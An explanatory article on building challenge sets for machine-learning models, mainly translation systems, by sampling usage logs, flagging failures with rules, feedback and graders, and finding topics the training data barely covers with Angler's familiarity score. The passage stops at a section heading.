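# Mining challenge sets for model weaknesses from training data and usage logs, and choosing which to act on

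## Challenge sets and why an average score hides weak spots

A challenge set is a small collection of examples that developers build to test a machine-learning model on one kind of input where they suspect it is weak. The practice goes back decades in machine translation, where linguists used to write the examples by hand. Developers now also extract them from the model's training data and from stored records of what people have asked it to do. They then have to choose which weak spots to repair, because a large model has more of them than any team has time to fix.

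*Angler* (Robertson, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Apple about a tool of the same name, describes a hypothetical engineer who speaks only English and works on a model that translates English into Chinese. Given the sentence "The fever burns you out", the model returns Chinese that means "fever will burn you to death". The engineer can't spot the error herself, and a user who needs the translation probably can't either. She finds it only because she has looked at health messages as a group and sent them to human translators to correct. *Opportunities for Human-centered Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Liebling, Robertson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed earlier studies and found that, in practice, healthcare providers were increasingly using machine translation when they could not arrange an interpreter. The review also found evidence that machine translation is used in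 law, immigration and policing.

### How a weak spot disappears into the average

Messages about fever form a slice, which is a subset of the data united by a property that a person can state. If a slice makes up a share *p* of traffic, the overall error rate is

overall error = *p* × (error in the slice) + (1 − *p*) × (error everywhere else).

Suppose fever messages are 1% of traffic and the model gets 40% of them wrong. They add 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.4 percentage points, to the overall error rate. If the model gets 5% of everything else wrong, the overall rate is 5.35%, and fixing every fever error would lower it to 4.95%. A developer who watched only the overall rate could easily mistake that change for noise, since the standard error on a random test set of 1,000 messages is about 0.7 points. That test set would contain around ten fever messages, and the model would mistranslate about four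 of them, along with making some fifty unrelated errors. To estimate the 40% error rate to within five points either way at 95% confidence, the developer needs about 370 fever messages, which means drawing some 37,000 messages at random or searching for fever messages directly.

Real translation scores show the same effect. The usual automatic scores compare the model's output with a reference, a translation a person has certified as correct. BLEU, the best known, measures how much of the wording the two share. Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, scored three English-to-French systems with BLEU on a standard test set, then counted how many of the difficult constructions in a challenge set each system handled correctly.

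| System | BLEU, standard test set | Success rate, challenge set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase-based | 34.2 | 31% |
| Phrase-based, with extra French text | 36.5 | 32% |
| Neural | 36.9 | 53% |

A developer reading only the BLEU column would conclude that the extra French text mattered a good deal and that the switch to a neural network hardly mattered. On the difficult constructions it was the other way round. (The 21-point gain does not mean that users saw 21% fewer errors, because the set consists of hard cases by design.)

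An average score can hide a weak spot partly because the affected cases are uncommon. *Automatically Extracting Challenge Sets for Non-local Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen and Abend, 2019) examines sentences in which the translation of one word depends on another word some distance away. Most grammatical links are short. In a standard English corpus, 62% join words at most one word apart, so a system can handle the long ones badly and lose very little on its average score.

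The problem has grown as models have improved. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2024 round of WMT, the annual machine translation evaluation, human judges almost always gave the best system for each language between 90 and 100 points out of 100. Scores that high leave little room to see where a system fails. The organisers responded the next year by choosing harder documents, using a model that predicts difficulty from the source text alone and keeping those it ranked hardest in news, speech and social media. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes this selection and also reports on six specialised test suites, in which leading systems still had trouble with non-standard input, technical terminology and grammatical gender.

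Some of the remaining failures are on very plain sentences. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 inputs across 109 languages that most of the tested models got wrong. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a feminine noun, although the rest of the sentence makes clear that they are men.

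### Random samples and challenge sets

A challenge set helps a developer find out where a model fails and why. Unlike the score on a random test sample, its score does not estimate how often the model fails overall.

*Last Translation Benchmark* accepts an example only if at least eight of ten automatic translations break one of the rules written for it and a human translation passes them all. Models do badly on the benchmark because its organisers chose examples that models fail, so Zouhar and colleagues say it is not meant to estimate a typical user's experience. Isabelle and colleagues took the same view of their own set, and held that predicting how a system will do on new text still requires a random selection of real text.

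The distinction predates both works. In *Test Suites for Natural Language Processing*, Balkan, Arnold and Meijer (1994) contrasted test suites (lists of specially constructed sentences) with test corpora (naturally occurring text). Developers preferred suites for locating faults, and buyers preferred corpora that resembled the texts they needed to process. Balkan and colleagues thought both groups could use both kinds.

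Challenge sets go by many names. Robertson and colleagues interviewed practitioners at Apple, who spoke of aggressor sets, golden test sets and stress tests. One of them thought a stress test was probably closer to reality than random sampling. That view can be consistent with the points above, because a random sample represents only the pool it comes from. Developers commonly test on a held-out part of the data they collected for training. This estimates the error rate on similar data, but users may be sending something different.

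Sampling real requests at random avoids this difficulty, and the translation team that worked with Robertson and colleagues had been doing so. But a random sample implicitly ranks problems by how often they come up, so a rare error about medication gets less attention than a common one about punctuation, regardless of which does more harm.

### From hand-written sentences to mined ones

The early test suites depended on their writers knowing where two languages differ. In Balkan and colleagues' example, "John likes Mary" becomes "Mary plaît à John" in French, with the two names swapped. Someone who writes such sentences by hand can keep the vocabulary simple and vary one construction at a time, so a failure has one likely cause. Balkan and colleagues also recorded the standard objection that some phenomena in these suites never occur in real life.

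Isabelle and colleagues applied the method to neural translation using 108 short English sentences in 26 categories. With two exceptions, they used only words that occurred at least 100 times in the training data, so that rare vocabulary could not explain a failure. Three bilingual judges answered one yes-or-no question about each translation, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, and ignored other faults. All three gave the same answer for 89% of the translations. The results were specific enough to act on. Google's system passed all six sentences that separate a preposition from its object ("the girl whom he was dancing with"), but failed all three with the verb "miss", where French swaps the subject and object.

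This kind of knowledge takes a lot of work to gather, and it does not carry over to another language pair, or even to the reverse direction of the same pair. Isabelle and Kuhn (2018), in *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation*, point out that a translator into French must choose between *savoir* and *connaître* for the English "know". They wrote a new set for French to English and remarked that ideally one would construct such sets automatically. The 2017 paper had already suggested starting with sentences in a system's own training data whose reference translation the system cannot reproduce.

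Choshen and Abend automated the search with grammatical rules. They ran a parser and a word-alignment program over existing collections of German and English sentence pairs and pulled out every sentence with a chosen construction, such as a German verb separated from its particle. They extracted 7,584 examples of that one construction from about 51,000 sentence pairs from books. Earlier hand-made sets had around ten examples per phenomenon. With thousands, a developer can use automatic scores instead of having a person judge every output.

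The extracted sentences were harder for both systems tested. BLEU was lower than on the full collection in 27 of 28 comparisons, although some of the sets drawn from news text had fewer than twenty sentences and deserve little weight. More convincingly, human judges found that the system translated the targeted German construction correctly 60% of the time when one word separated its parts, 54% when two words did and 38% when five did. About one in seven of the automatically extracted sentences did not contain the construction the rule was supposed to find.

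Mining of this kind shows that a construction occurs in real text, and roughly how often, but it finds only what somebody thought to write a rule for. No linguist's list of English–Chinese divergences would have an entry for fever, for example. Zouhar and colleagues similarly object that targeted sets in general rely on already knowing the sources of difficulty, so they asked 260 contributors for sentences that models get wrong. They also object that programs that generate hard sentences often produce unnatural ones. Mining real requests avoids that problem, and it can find weaknesses that nobody had listed if there is some way to tell which requests went wrong.

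### What training data and usage logs each lack

That proviso is the main difficulty, and how serious it is depends on where the examples come from. Much of the training data for translation consists of sentence pairs, so each example comes with a reference translation and a program can score the model on it immediately. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, describes a recent version of the search. The team translated their training documents with an early version of the model and had an automatic judge look for errors. They kept a document only if the model made major errors on it or, where a human translation existed, did worse than the human. The early model handled more than 90% of the documents without major errors, so documents drawn at random would have taught it little. Cohere was selecting documents for further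 training, but the same filter would also yield candidates for a challenge set.

Training data has two drawbacks as a source of challenge examples. The model has usually seen the examples already, so success on them proves little, although failure is strong evidence of a weakness. The examples may also differ from the inputs users send. How well training data represents those inputs is called coverage. Where coverage is poor, developers expect the model to perform poorly, but they have few scored examples to confirm this.

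Usage logs are records of what users sent to a deployed model and what it returned. They show what people ask for and how often. They contain no reference translations, so nothing in the log entry for the fever sentence shows that the model's translation was wrong, and somebody has to pay a translator to find out. The WMT organisers did this on a small scale in 2025. They took part of their Czech test data from messages that users of a public translation service had agreed to share, removed identifying details and commissioned human translations.

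Angler combines training data and usage logs. In the fever scenario, the engineer picks out a group of health messages partly because its average ChrF score is low, at 0.39. ChrF measures how many short runs of characters the output shares with the reference translation. That average comes entirely from the training examples in the group. For the messages people actually sent, she has only indirect signs of translation quality, chiefly a familiarity score, which estimates how typical a message is of the training data. A low familiarity score is a reason to suspect the translation and have someone check it.

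Privacy limits what anyone outside a company can learn from logs. Robertson and colleagues worked with records from users who had opted in, but they could not show those records in the paper, so they used public texts for the demonstration. In 2022, Liebling and colleagues knew of no published research that had used translation logs to study how people behave online.

### The order of the work

A team that mines challenge sets starts by sampling its logs and flagging requests that the model probably handled badly. It also compares the logs with the training data to find topics that the training data barely covers. It then sorts the flagged examples into slices that a person can describe, such as "questions about fever", and tests each suspected slice on fresh examples, since a group picked for its errors will sometimes look bad by chance. The team ranks the confirmed slices by error rate,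 frequency and stakes, then chooses which to work on within its limited budget. After the fix, which often means new training data for the slice, the team checks that the errors are gone and that nothing else has got worse. To learn how often users will still encounter the failure, it needs a representative sample. For example, it can replay logged conversations with the new model, which developers call a deployment simulation.

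## Sampling usage logs and flagging likely failures in them

A popular model answers far more requests in a day than a team could read, so the team draws a sample and uses quick checks to decide which answers people should review. The sample misses some failures because it leaves out some users and kinds of work entirely, and each check misses some bad answers and flags some good ones.

### Drawing the sample

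In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI by drawing user turns uniformly at random. A turn is one message from the user and the reply to it. For each turn, they kept only the conversation up to and including the user's message. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

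A sample of turns estimates the share of replies that fail, while a sample of conversations estimates the share of conversations that contain a failure. When a team samples turns, a twenty-turn conversation has twenty chances of selection. If 1% of replies fail independently, about 18% of twenty-turn conversations contain a failure, so a team that confuses the two rates can badly misjudge how often users run into trouble. Neither sample estimates the share of users affected, and one account running a script can supply much of either sample unless the team caps how many turns it takes from each account.

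It is less clear what period to sample from. A long window covers more kinds of use and averages out seasonal changes, while a short recent one is closer to future traffic. Williams and colleagues chose a long window and later suspected that a short one would have been better. For the typical kind of misbehaviour they tracked, the rate changed more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions during those months, so the cause is unclear. The age of the data probably matters less for mining challenge sets. A two-year-old message about fever is still a fair test of translating such messages, although it is poor evidence of how often people send them now.

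Rarer faults take larger samples to find. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* random draws all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, similarly calculate that a fault needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. For a fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the same chance takes about 30,000 draws. A challenge set needs more than one example, and collecting a hundred examples of that fault would take about a million draws on average.

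For rarer faults, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which means drawing more messages from the places where trouble is likely and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. A team might sample medical messages at ten times the normal rate, then count each one as a tenth of a message when estimating how common a fault is. This only helps if the team has some idea where to look for the fault.

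### What the exclusions hide

The table lists the OpenAI traffic that Williams and colleagues left out of their sample. The right-hand column is inferred from what each product is for.

| Left out | What probably goes missing |
| --- | --- |
| Users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models | People and professions that are careful about privacy |
| Temporary Chats | Questions that people did not want to keep on record, such as medical and legal ones |
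| ChatGPT Enterprise | Work inside companies |
| API traffic | Requests sent by other firms' software, including bulk translation |
| Codex, a coding agent | Long tasks in which the model edits files and runs programs |
| Conversations with file attachments | Letters, forms and photographs that someone needs explained or translated |
| OpenAI employees | Mostly testing, so the sample may be more typical without it |

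Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attachments because of a limitation in the processing software. They studied about 120,000 Codex sessions separately, all from OpenAI's own staff. They say that their estimates best represent the filtered traffic. Whatever the reason for an exclusion, such a sample misses the clinic whose software translates through the API and the patient who attaches a photograph of a prescription. Drawing more conversations would not help, because the excluded ones cannot be selected. A team that cares about those uses has to get consent and collect examples separately.

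### WildChat, a public substitute

Researchers outside the large AI companies cannot see these logs, and many of them use WildChat (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) instead. To build it, the team put two free chatbots online, one running GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4. Users needed no account but had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm a second notice before chatting. The published set contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, dated April 2023 to May 2024. Software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses. The team also replaced each user's internet address with a hash, a scrambled code that lets researchers link conversations from one address without seeing it.

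WildChat covers 68 languages, and about 53% of its turns are in English. Of 1,000 English conversations that the team classified, 62% were "assisting or creative writing" and 7% were coding. One-turn conversations would make up about 59% of a random sample of conversations but, since the average conversation has 2.5 turns, only about 23% of a random sample of turns.

The data is also two to three years out of date and includes few tasks for agents, according to Sheahan and Carroll, who tested whether it could stand in for OpenAI's private logs when forecasting failures. In 3% of their sample, the user only said hello. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and addresses late in the data. It leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid what seems to be mostly non-conversational activity.

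De-identification is a particular problem for translation. A translation should carry over names, phone numbers and web addresses intact, but once software has blanked them out, nobody can check whether the model did this. A team with its own logs can avoid the problem by running those checks inside the secure system before it removes these details.

### Summaries in place of transcripts

Companies have difficulty studying their own usage logs because employees should not browse users' private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for dealing with this. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Another program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a standard clustering algorithm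 groups the embeddings. A model then titles and summarizes each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts see instead of the conversations.

Four safeguards protect users:

- The prompt for the first summary tells the model to omit private details.
- Clio discards any group with too few accounts or too few conversations.
- The prompt for the group summary repeats the instruction about private details.
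- A further model reads the finished summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

In a check on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in Clio's final output. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio mainly shows what people ask for, but Tamkin and colleagues also used it to find mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. They had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average score in each group of conversations with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they didn't, the classifiers had often flagged harmless requests for help with a CV and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The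 team treated the model's score as correct for this comparison, but a disagreement shows only that one of the two is wrong, so someone should check the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguards make Clio nearly useless for finding rare faults, because a fault that affects five people never forms a large enough group. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the size limits and the final check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines whether private information can be extracted from Clio's summaries despite the ordinary safeguards. *Urania* (2025) replaces the informal safeguards with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published summaries would be almost equally likely if any one conversation were missing. This guarantee also has to hide faults that occur in only a handful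 of conversations.

### Rules that check the output

The easiest way to flag a failure is with a unit test, a rule that looks for something in the input and checks that the output contains its counterpart. Robertson and colleagues extended a set of these rules that Apple's translation team already had. Each rule uses a regular expression, a pattern that a program matches against text.

| Rule | English input | Passes | Fails |
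| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same emoji | A sentence with an emoji | The same emoji appears | The emoji is missing or different |
| Same web address | "Visit" and an address | The address is unchanged | The address has lost its first three letters |
| No new profanity | You painted eggs. | Pintaste huevos. | Pintaste cojones. |
| Exclamation stays | Please sit down! | ¡Por favor siéntate! | Por favor siéntate |
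| Question stays | Will I have a scar? | ¿Tendré una cicatriz? | Tendré una cicatriz? |
| Same numeral | It was in 2015. | Fue en 2015. | Fue en 2051. |

In the profanity example, the model used a coarse word for testicles. Some rules depend on the language. Spanish needs an opening question mark as well as a closing one, and Chinese has its own question mark character. One Chinese translation failed the address rule because the dot in the address had become a Chinese full stop.

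Angler puts everything that fails a given rule into one challenge set. Checking a rule doesn't require a reference translation or someone who reads Spanish, and it takes little enough compute to run on every message in the log.

But the rules check only the surface of the text. The mistranslated fever sentence passes all of them because it has no numeral, address, emoji or question for the model to lose. The rules also raise false alarms. A strict numeral rule would reject "tres niños" for "3 children" and 1.500 for 1,500, though both can be correct. Running each rule on the human translations in the training data is one way to measure how often this happens. If a rule rejects many of them, it probably needs rewriting.

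Developers of chat assistants can write similar rules for requests that a program can check, such as a word limit, but a program can't check most of what people ask for.

### Complaints, ratings and second attempts

Users sometimes show in a chat that an answer was bad. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model search chat logs for four kinds of negative feedback: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out a mistake and corrects it, points out a mistake without correcting it, or asks for clarification. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) sets out rules for labelling software developers' messages to an AI assistant. A developer is labelled dissatisfied if the developer complains, the assistant apologises, or the assistant's last suggestion has caused a new error. If the developer only pastes in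 an error message, the label is "cannot judge".

Negative feedback does not always point to a fault. For example, a user may ask for a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a second model to keep only the feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it kept 48%. A human reviewer thought 86% of a sample of its decisions were right. So roughly half of the negative feedback in these logs was about one user's wishes, and a team that flagged all of it would send its reviewers many conversations in which the model had not failed.

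The bigger problem is that users leave some errors unreported. One practitioner whom Robertson and colleagues interviewed said that reporting an error takes effort and willingness, and that people won't do it for every error they meet. Translation is about the worst case, because a user who cannot read the output does not know there is anything to report. The recipient of the message may well notice, but their puzzled reply does not usually reach the log.

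*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates how often users don't signal a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were visible, and the rest were mixed.

These figures need some care because most of the conversations had only one turn, so the user left before having a chance to complain. The invisible share was 50% among conversations with several turns, which is probably a better guide to how often people stay silent while still talking to the model. The labels also come from models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 86% of cases when each read the transcripts, and on 94% when both used a short list of signs that models had already extracted. The study's results rely on the 94% figure,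 but two models reading the same summary will tend to agree whether or not the summary is right.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but that was almost guaranteed because all 2,000 conversations had a single turn and no user was there to react to the new answers.

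Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it break. A team that mined only complaints would collect many programming failures and few from subjects where users accept answers without checking them.

Asking users directly avoids some of this. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) gave college students a browser extension for reporting on their ChatGPT conversations. Each report linked the transcript to the student's purpose, a note on how the conversation went and a rating from 1 to 5. Of 194 conversations, 23.1% contained a failure. The average rating was 3.02 for those conversations and 4.54 for the rest.

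That gap makes ratings look like a better detector than they are. The researchers counted a failure only if the student's note or rating showed that the goal had not been met, so low ratings were part of the definition. Only about 12 of the 194 conversations received a 1 or a 2, so flagging those would have caught at most about 12 of the 45 failures. One student rated a conversation 4 out of 5 after sixteen follow-up messages, while noting that the answers were inaccurate about a tenth of the time.

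Looking for follow-up messages would have found more failures. Students reported failures in 30% of conversations with a follow-up and 12% of those without. By those figures, flagging every conversation with a follow-up would have found about 36 of the 45 failures, along with about 83 conversations without one. Follow-ups are therefore useful for narrowing a search, but they don't establish that a particular conversation failed. The students also chose which conversations to report, so these rates don't describe ChatGPT use in general.

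Researchers disagree about how useful the content of feedback is. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that training on it helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the automatic grading was at fault, not the feedback.

### Graders and quality estimation

A grader is a language model prompted to judge whether a response has a stated fault. The usual procedure is to define the fault, compare the grader's answers with human labels on a few hundred conversations, and then freeze the prompt so that counts from different months are comparable. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade 20 kinds of misbehaviour this way. Their graders label only the last reply, so an earlier mistake counts only if that turn is also sampled.

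For translation, quality estimation models take a source sentence and its translation and predict the score a human would give, without a reference. A team can also prompt a general language model to list the errors, much as Cohere's automatic judge did for its training documents. Of the three ways of flagging failures, this is the only one with a real chance of catching the fever sentence.

A grader may be weak in the same places as the model it grades. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on chat responses by dividing faulty answers into those a model could repair unaided and those it could repair only with a user's feedback. When the same model had to choose between a good and a bad repair written by a smaller model, it chose correctly 88% of the time on the first group and 72% on the second. If translation is similar, which is a guess, quality estimation will be least reliable on unusual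 dialects and specialist vocabulary, where a team most needs it.

How well graders agree with people depends heavily on the task. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters when faults are rare. Two reviewers who each mark a random 1% of conversations as faulty will agree 98% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

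Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured kappa for a grader that read a user's complaint and judged whether a revised answer had dealt with it. Kappa was 0.81 when they had planted an error in a good answer, so the correct repair was known. It was 0.24, which is poor, on real conversations, where users often complain without saying what the right answer would have been. A team that validates a grader only on planted errors can expect the grader to do worse on usage logs.

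The wording of the question matters too. The researchers took cases in which a revision written with the user's feedback had fixed the problem and a revision written without it had not, and asked a grader which was better. On real conversations, the grader chose the working fix in 34% of cases for one model's revisions and 54% for another's. Those percentages depend on the same labels that agreed poorly with people, so the results on planted errors, 55% and 81%, are more reliable. The grader was the same model that had agreed well with people on planted errors when it was shown the complaint. A grader is evidently much more useful when it has a specific fault to look for than when it gives a general opinion on quality.

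People do not always agree either. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged replies to users in distress reached the same conclusion 71–77% of the time. Where people disagree, there is no single human answer for a grader to match.

Using two detectors helps when their mistakes differ. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over WildChat. One flagged 8.1% of user messages and the other 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. The researchers read messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. If all the flags were right and the two classifiers missed things independently, the true rate would be about 8.1 × 6.1 / 3.7, or 13%, and the pair together would have missed about a fifth of the toxic messages. Real classifiers tend to miss the same things, so the share missed could be larger.

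Searching for failures, which might save money over grading every conversation, worked poorly in *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026). The paper used a small model to read 507,729 WildChat conversations from 2025, then used the model's flags to build 40 searches for particular failures, such as an assistant breaking a formatting instruction several turns after receiving it. On average, keyword search put under 1% of the matching conversations in its first 100 results, and the best embedding search managed 26%. GPT-5.2 found 84% when it could read through a pool certain to contain them, though GPT-5 had helped decide what counted as a match, which probably inflates its score. Failures like these leave few words to search for, so a model or person has to read each conversation.

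The small model flagged 2.9% of conversations, whereas Opus 4.6 found failures in 63% of those it labelled for Potts and Sudhof. The two groups used different years of WildChat, with different models answering, and Tchuindjo and colleagues took their conversations from the period that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* discards as irregular. But much of the twentyfold difference must come from what each grader counted as a failure, so a flag rate is hard to interpret without that definition.

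### Why most flags for a rare fault are wrong

Even a very accurate grader produces mostly false alarms when the fault is rare. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a grader catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations:

- 100 are faulty, and the grader flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are fine, and the grader flags about 1,000 of them.
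- Of the 1,090 flags, 90 are real, or about 8%.

OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and compares the difficulty of detecting them to that of testing for a rare disease.

This grader is excellent for finding examples. Reviewers would read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations for each faulty one they found, but only about twelve flagged by the grader. Reviewing all 1,090 flags at three minutes each would take about 55 hours, which is affordable in English but less so when every reviewer has to be a professional translator.

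For measuring how common the fault is, the raw flags are misleading. They suggest a rate of 0.109%, nearly eleven times the truth. In principle the team can correct for this:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

With the numbers above, the formula gives the correct rate, 0.01%. But if the false-alarm rate were 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the same number of flags would imply a true rate of 0.021%, over twice as high. Measuring the false-alarm rate that precisely would take human labels on nearly 400,000 good conversations. Reviewing the flagged conversations and counting the real failures is much easier.

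The reviewers' decisions need checking as well. If they wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms, they add 50 good conversations to the 90 faulty ones, and over a third of the resulting challenge set shows no failure. A second person can check every confirmed case with little extra work, since there are only about 140.

None of this recovers the ten faulty conversations that the grader missed. They are among nearly 999,000 unflagged ones, and no realistic random check would find them. A team can estimate what share of errors the grader catches by planting errors in good answers, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did, and counting how many it finds. For translation, a planted error might be a changed dosage or a deleted "not". The estimate will probably be too high, because the graders in that study did better on planted errors than on real ones.

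Adding a second grader can reduce the number of flagged conversations that people have to read. If it keeps 90% of the real faults and 10% of the false alarms, reviewers receive 181 conversations, of which 81 contain real faults. This assumes that the two graders don't make the same mistakes, which is doubtful if both are similar language models.

Running the grader where the fault is common often helps more. If 1 in 100 conversations in a group has the fault, about 90% of the original grader's flags would be correct.

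## Finding what users ask for that the training data barely covers

Graders produce a smaller share of false alarms where faults are common, so a team needs some idea of where faults are likely. A reasonable guess is that a model does badly on subjects that users often raise but its training data seldom mentions. To look for these subjects, a team needs only a way to compare two large collections of text, the usage logs and the training data. It doesn't need complaints, references or graders.

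Comparing requests with the training data is easy when every request already has a label. One practitioner told Robertson and colleagues that a classifier's developers might expect balanced classes and then find almost 90% of the traffic in one class. Translation requests arrive without labels, so Angler's pipeline has to compare the texts themselves.

### Angler's pipeline

The pipeline starts with a sentence transformer, a neural network that turns each sentence into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings, such as "I have a temperature" and "My fever is worse", should have embeddings that are close together.

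It is hard to estimate how crowded a region is in 768 dimensions, because even a large collection of sentences leaves nearly all of the space empty. Robertson and colleagues therefore used UMAP to draw a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. UMAP links each sentence to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then arranges the sentences on a plane so that linked ones stay close together. The team tried about 200 combinations of settings on about 47,000 training sentences and picked one that spread the sentences out while keeping local clusters together.

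The next step, kernel density estimation, measures how crowded the map is at any position. It puts a small bell-shaped hill on every training sentence and averages the heights of all the hills at that position. A standard formula, Silverman's rule, sets the width of the hills, known as the bandwidth. The familiarity score of a logged sentence is the natural logarithm of the average height at its place (*x*, *y*) on the map:

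FA(*x*, *y*) = log [ (1/*n*) × Σ exp(−½ **d**ᵢᵀ **H**⁻¹ **d**ᵢ) / (2π√|**H**|) ]

Here *n* is the number of training sentences, **d**ᵢ is the difference between the logged sentence's position and that of training sentence *i*, and **H** is a matrix that sets the width and shape of the hills. With unit bandwidth, the exponent is minus half the squared distance.

Suppose the training data has three sentences, at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the bandwidth is one. The table shows how the score is calculated for a logged sentence at (0,0) and another at (4,4).

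| | Logged sentence at (0,0) | Logged sentence at (4,4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distances to the training sentences | 0, 1, 1 | 32, 25, 25 |
| Hill heights, exp(−½ × squared distance) | 1, 0.607, 0.607 | 0.00000011, 0.0000037, 0.0000037 |
| Average height | 0.738 | 0.0000025 |
| Divided by 2π | 0.117 | 0.00000040 |
| Familiarity score (natural log) | −2.1 | −14.7 |

The gap of 12.6 means the estimated density is about 290,000 times higher at the first position. Scores are only useful for comparing sentences on the same map, since a different bandwidth or UMAP setting would change them all.

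Computing the score exactly requires measuring the distance from each logged sentence to all 47,000 training sentences. Robertson and colleagues avoided this by laying a 200 by 200 grid over the map and computing the density once for each of its 40,000 cells. They then gave each logged sentence the density of its cell. For a million logged sentences, this cuts density calculations by a factor of 25.

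The grid covers only the range of the training sentences, and a logged sentence outside the grid takes the value of the nearest cell. In the example, the grid would end at (1,1), so the sentence at (4,4) would score about −2.5 instead of −14.7. A team that uses this shortcut should extend the grid well past the training data, or mark everything outside it as unfamiliar.

Angler then takes the 50,000 logged sentences with the lowest familiarity scores and groups them with BERTopic, which clusters texts by their embeddings and picks out the words that distinguish each cluster. Angler keeps the 100 largest groups, such as one about headaches. Because Angler always takes the lowest-scoring sentences, it would produce a similar list of "unfamiliar" topics even if the training data covered the logs very well.

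These topics contain only logged sentences, which have no reference translations. To get some indication of translation quality, Angler picks 15 random sentences from each topic and adds training sentences that lie within a distance of 0.6 of at least one of them in the full embedding space. The team chose this cut-off by inspecting the results. For embeddings of length one, which are common, it corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

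### Train ratio and ChrF

One of two further measures for each topic is its train ratio, the share of its sentences that come from the training data. A topic with 300 logged sentences and 100 training sentences has a train ratio of 25%. A low ratio suggests that people ask about the subject more than the training data covers it. It can also mean that the topic is broad, because 15 seeds reach a smaller part of a broad topic. Robertson and colleagues point out that familiarity and train ratio correlate because of how they calculated the two measures, so low values on both are not independent evidence.

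The other measure, ChrF, compares runs of one to six characters in the output and the reference, ignoring spaces. If *P* is the average share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, and *R* is the average share of the reference's runs that also occur in the output, the usual version is

ChrF = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*),

which gives more weight to *R*, and so to leaving nothing out.

ChrF is easy to compute but doesn't measure meaning. If the reference for "It was in 2015" is "Fue en 2015.", the output "Fue en 2051." scores 0.63 despite getting the year wrong, while "Ocurrió en 2015." ("It happened in 2015"), which would be acceptable in most contexts, scores 0.54. ChrF is more reliable when averaged over many sentences. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, reproduces results from the 2026 WMT evaluation of metrics, in which ChrF reached 0.890 on a measure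 of how accurately it ranks whole systems. Its correlation with human judgments of individual passages was 0.601.

A larger problem is that Angler can compute ChrF only on training sentences, which are the part of the topic that the data does cover. A high score is weak evidence that the model handles requests less like the training sentences, and a topic with no similar training sentences has no score. Teams can now avoid this by scoring the logged translations directly with a grader that needs no reference translation, as *Hy-MT3* does for a test set without references.

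### How the familiarity score can mislead

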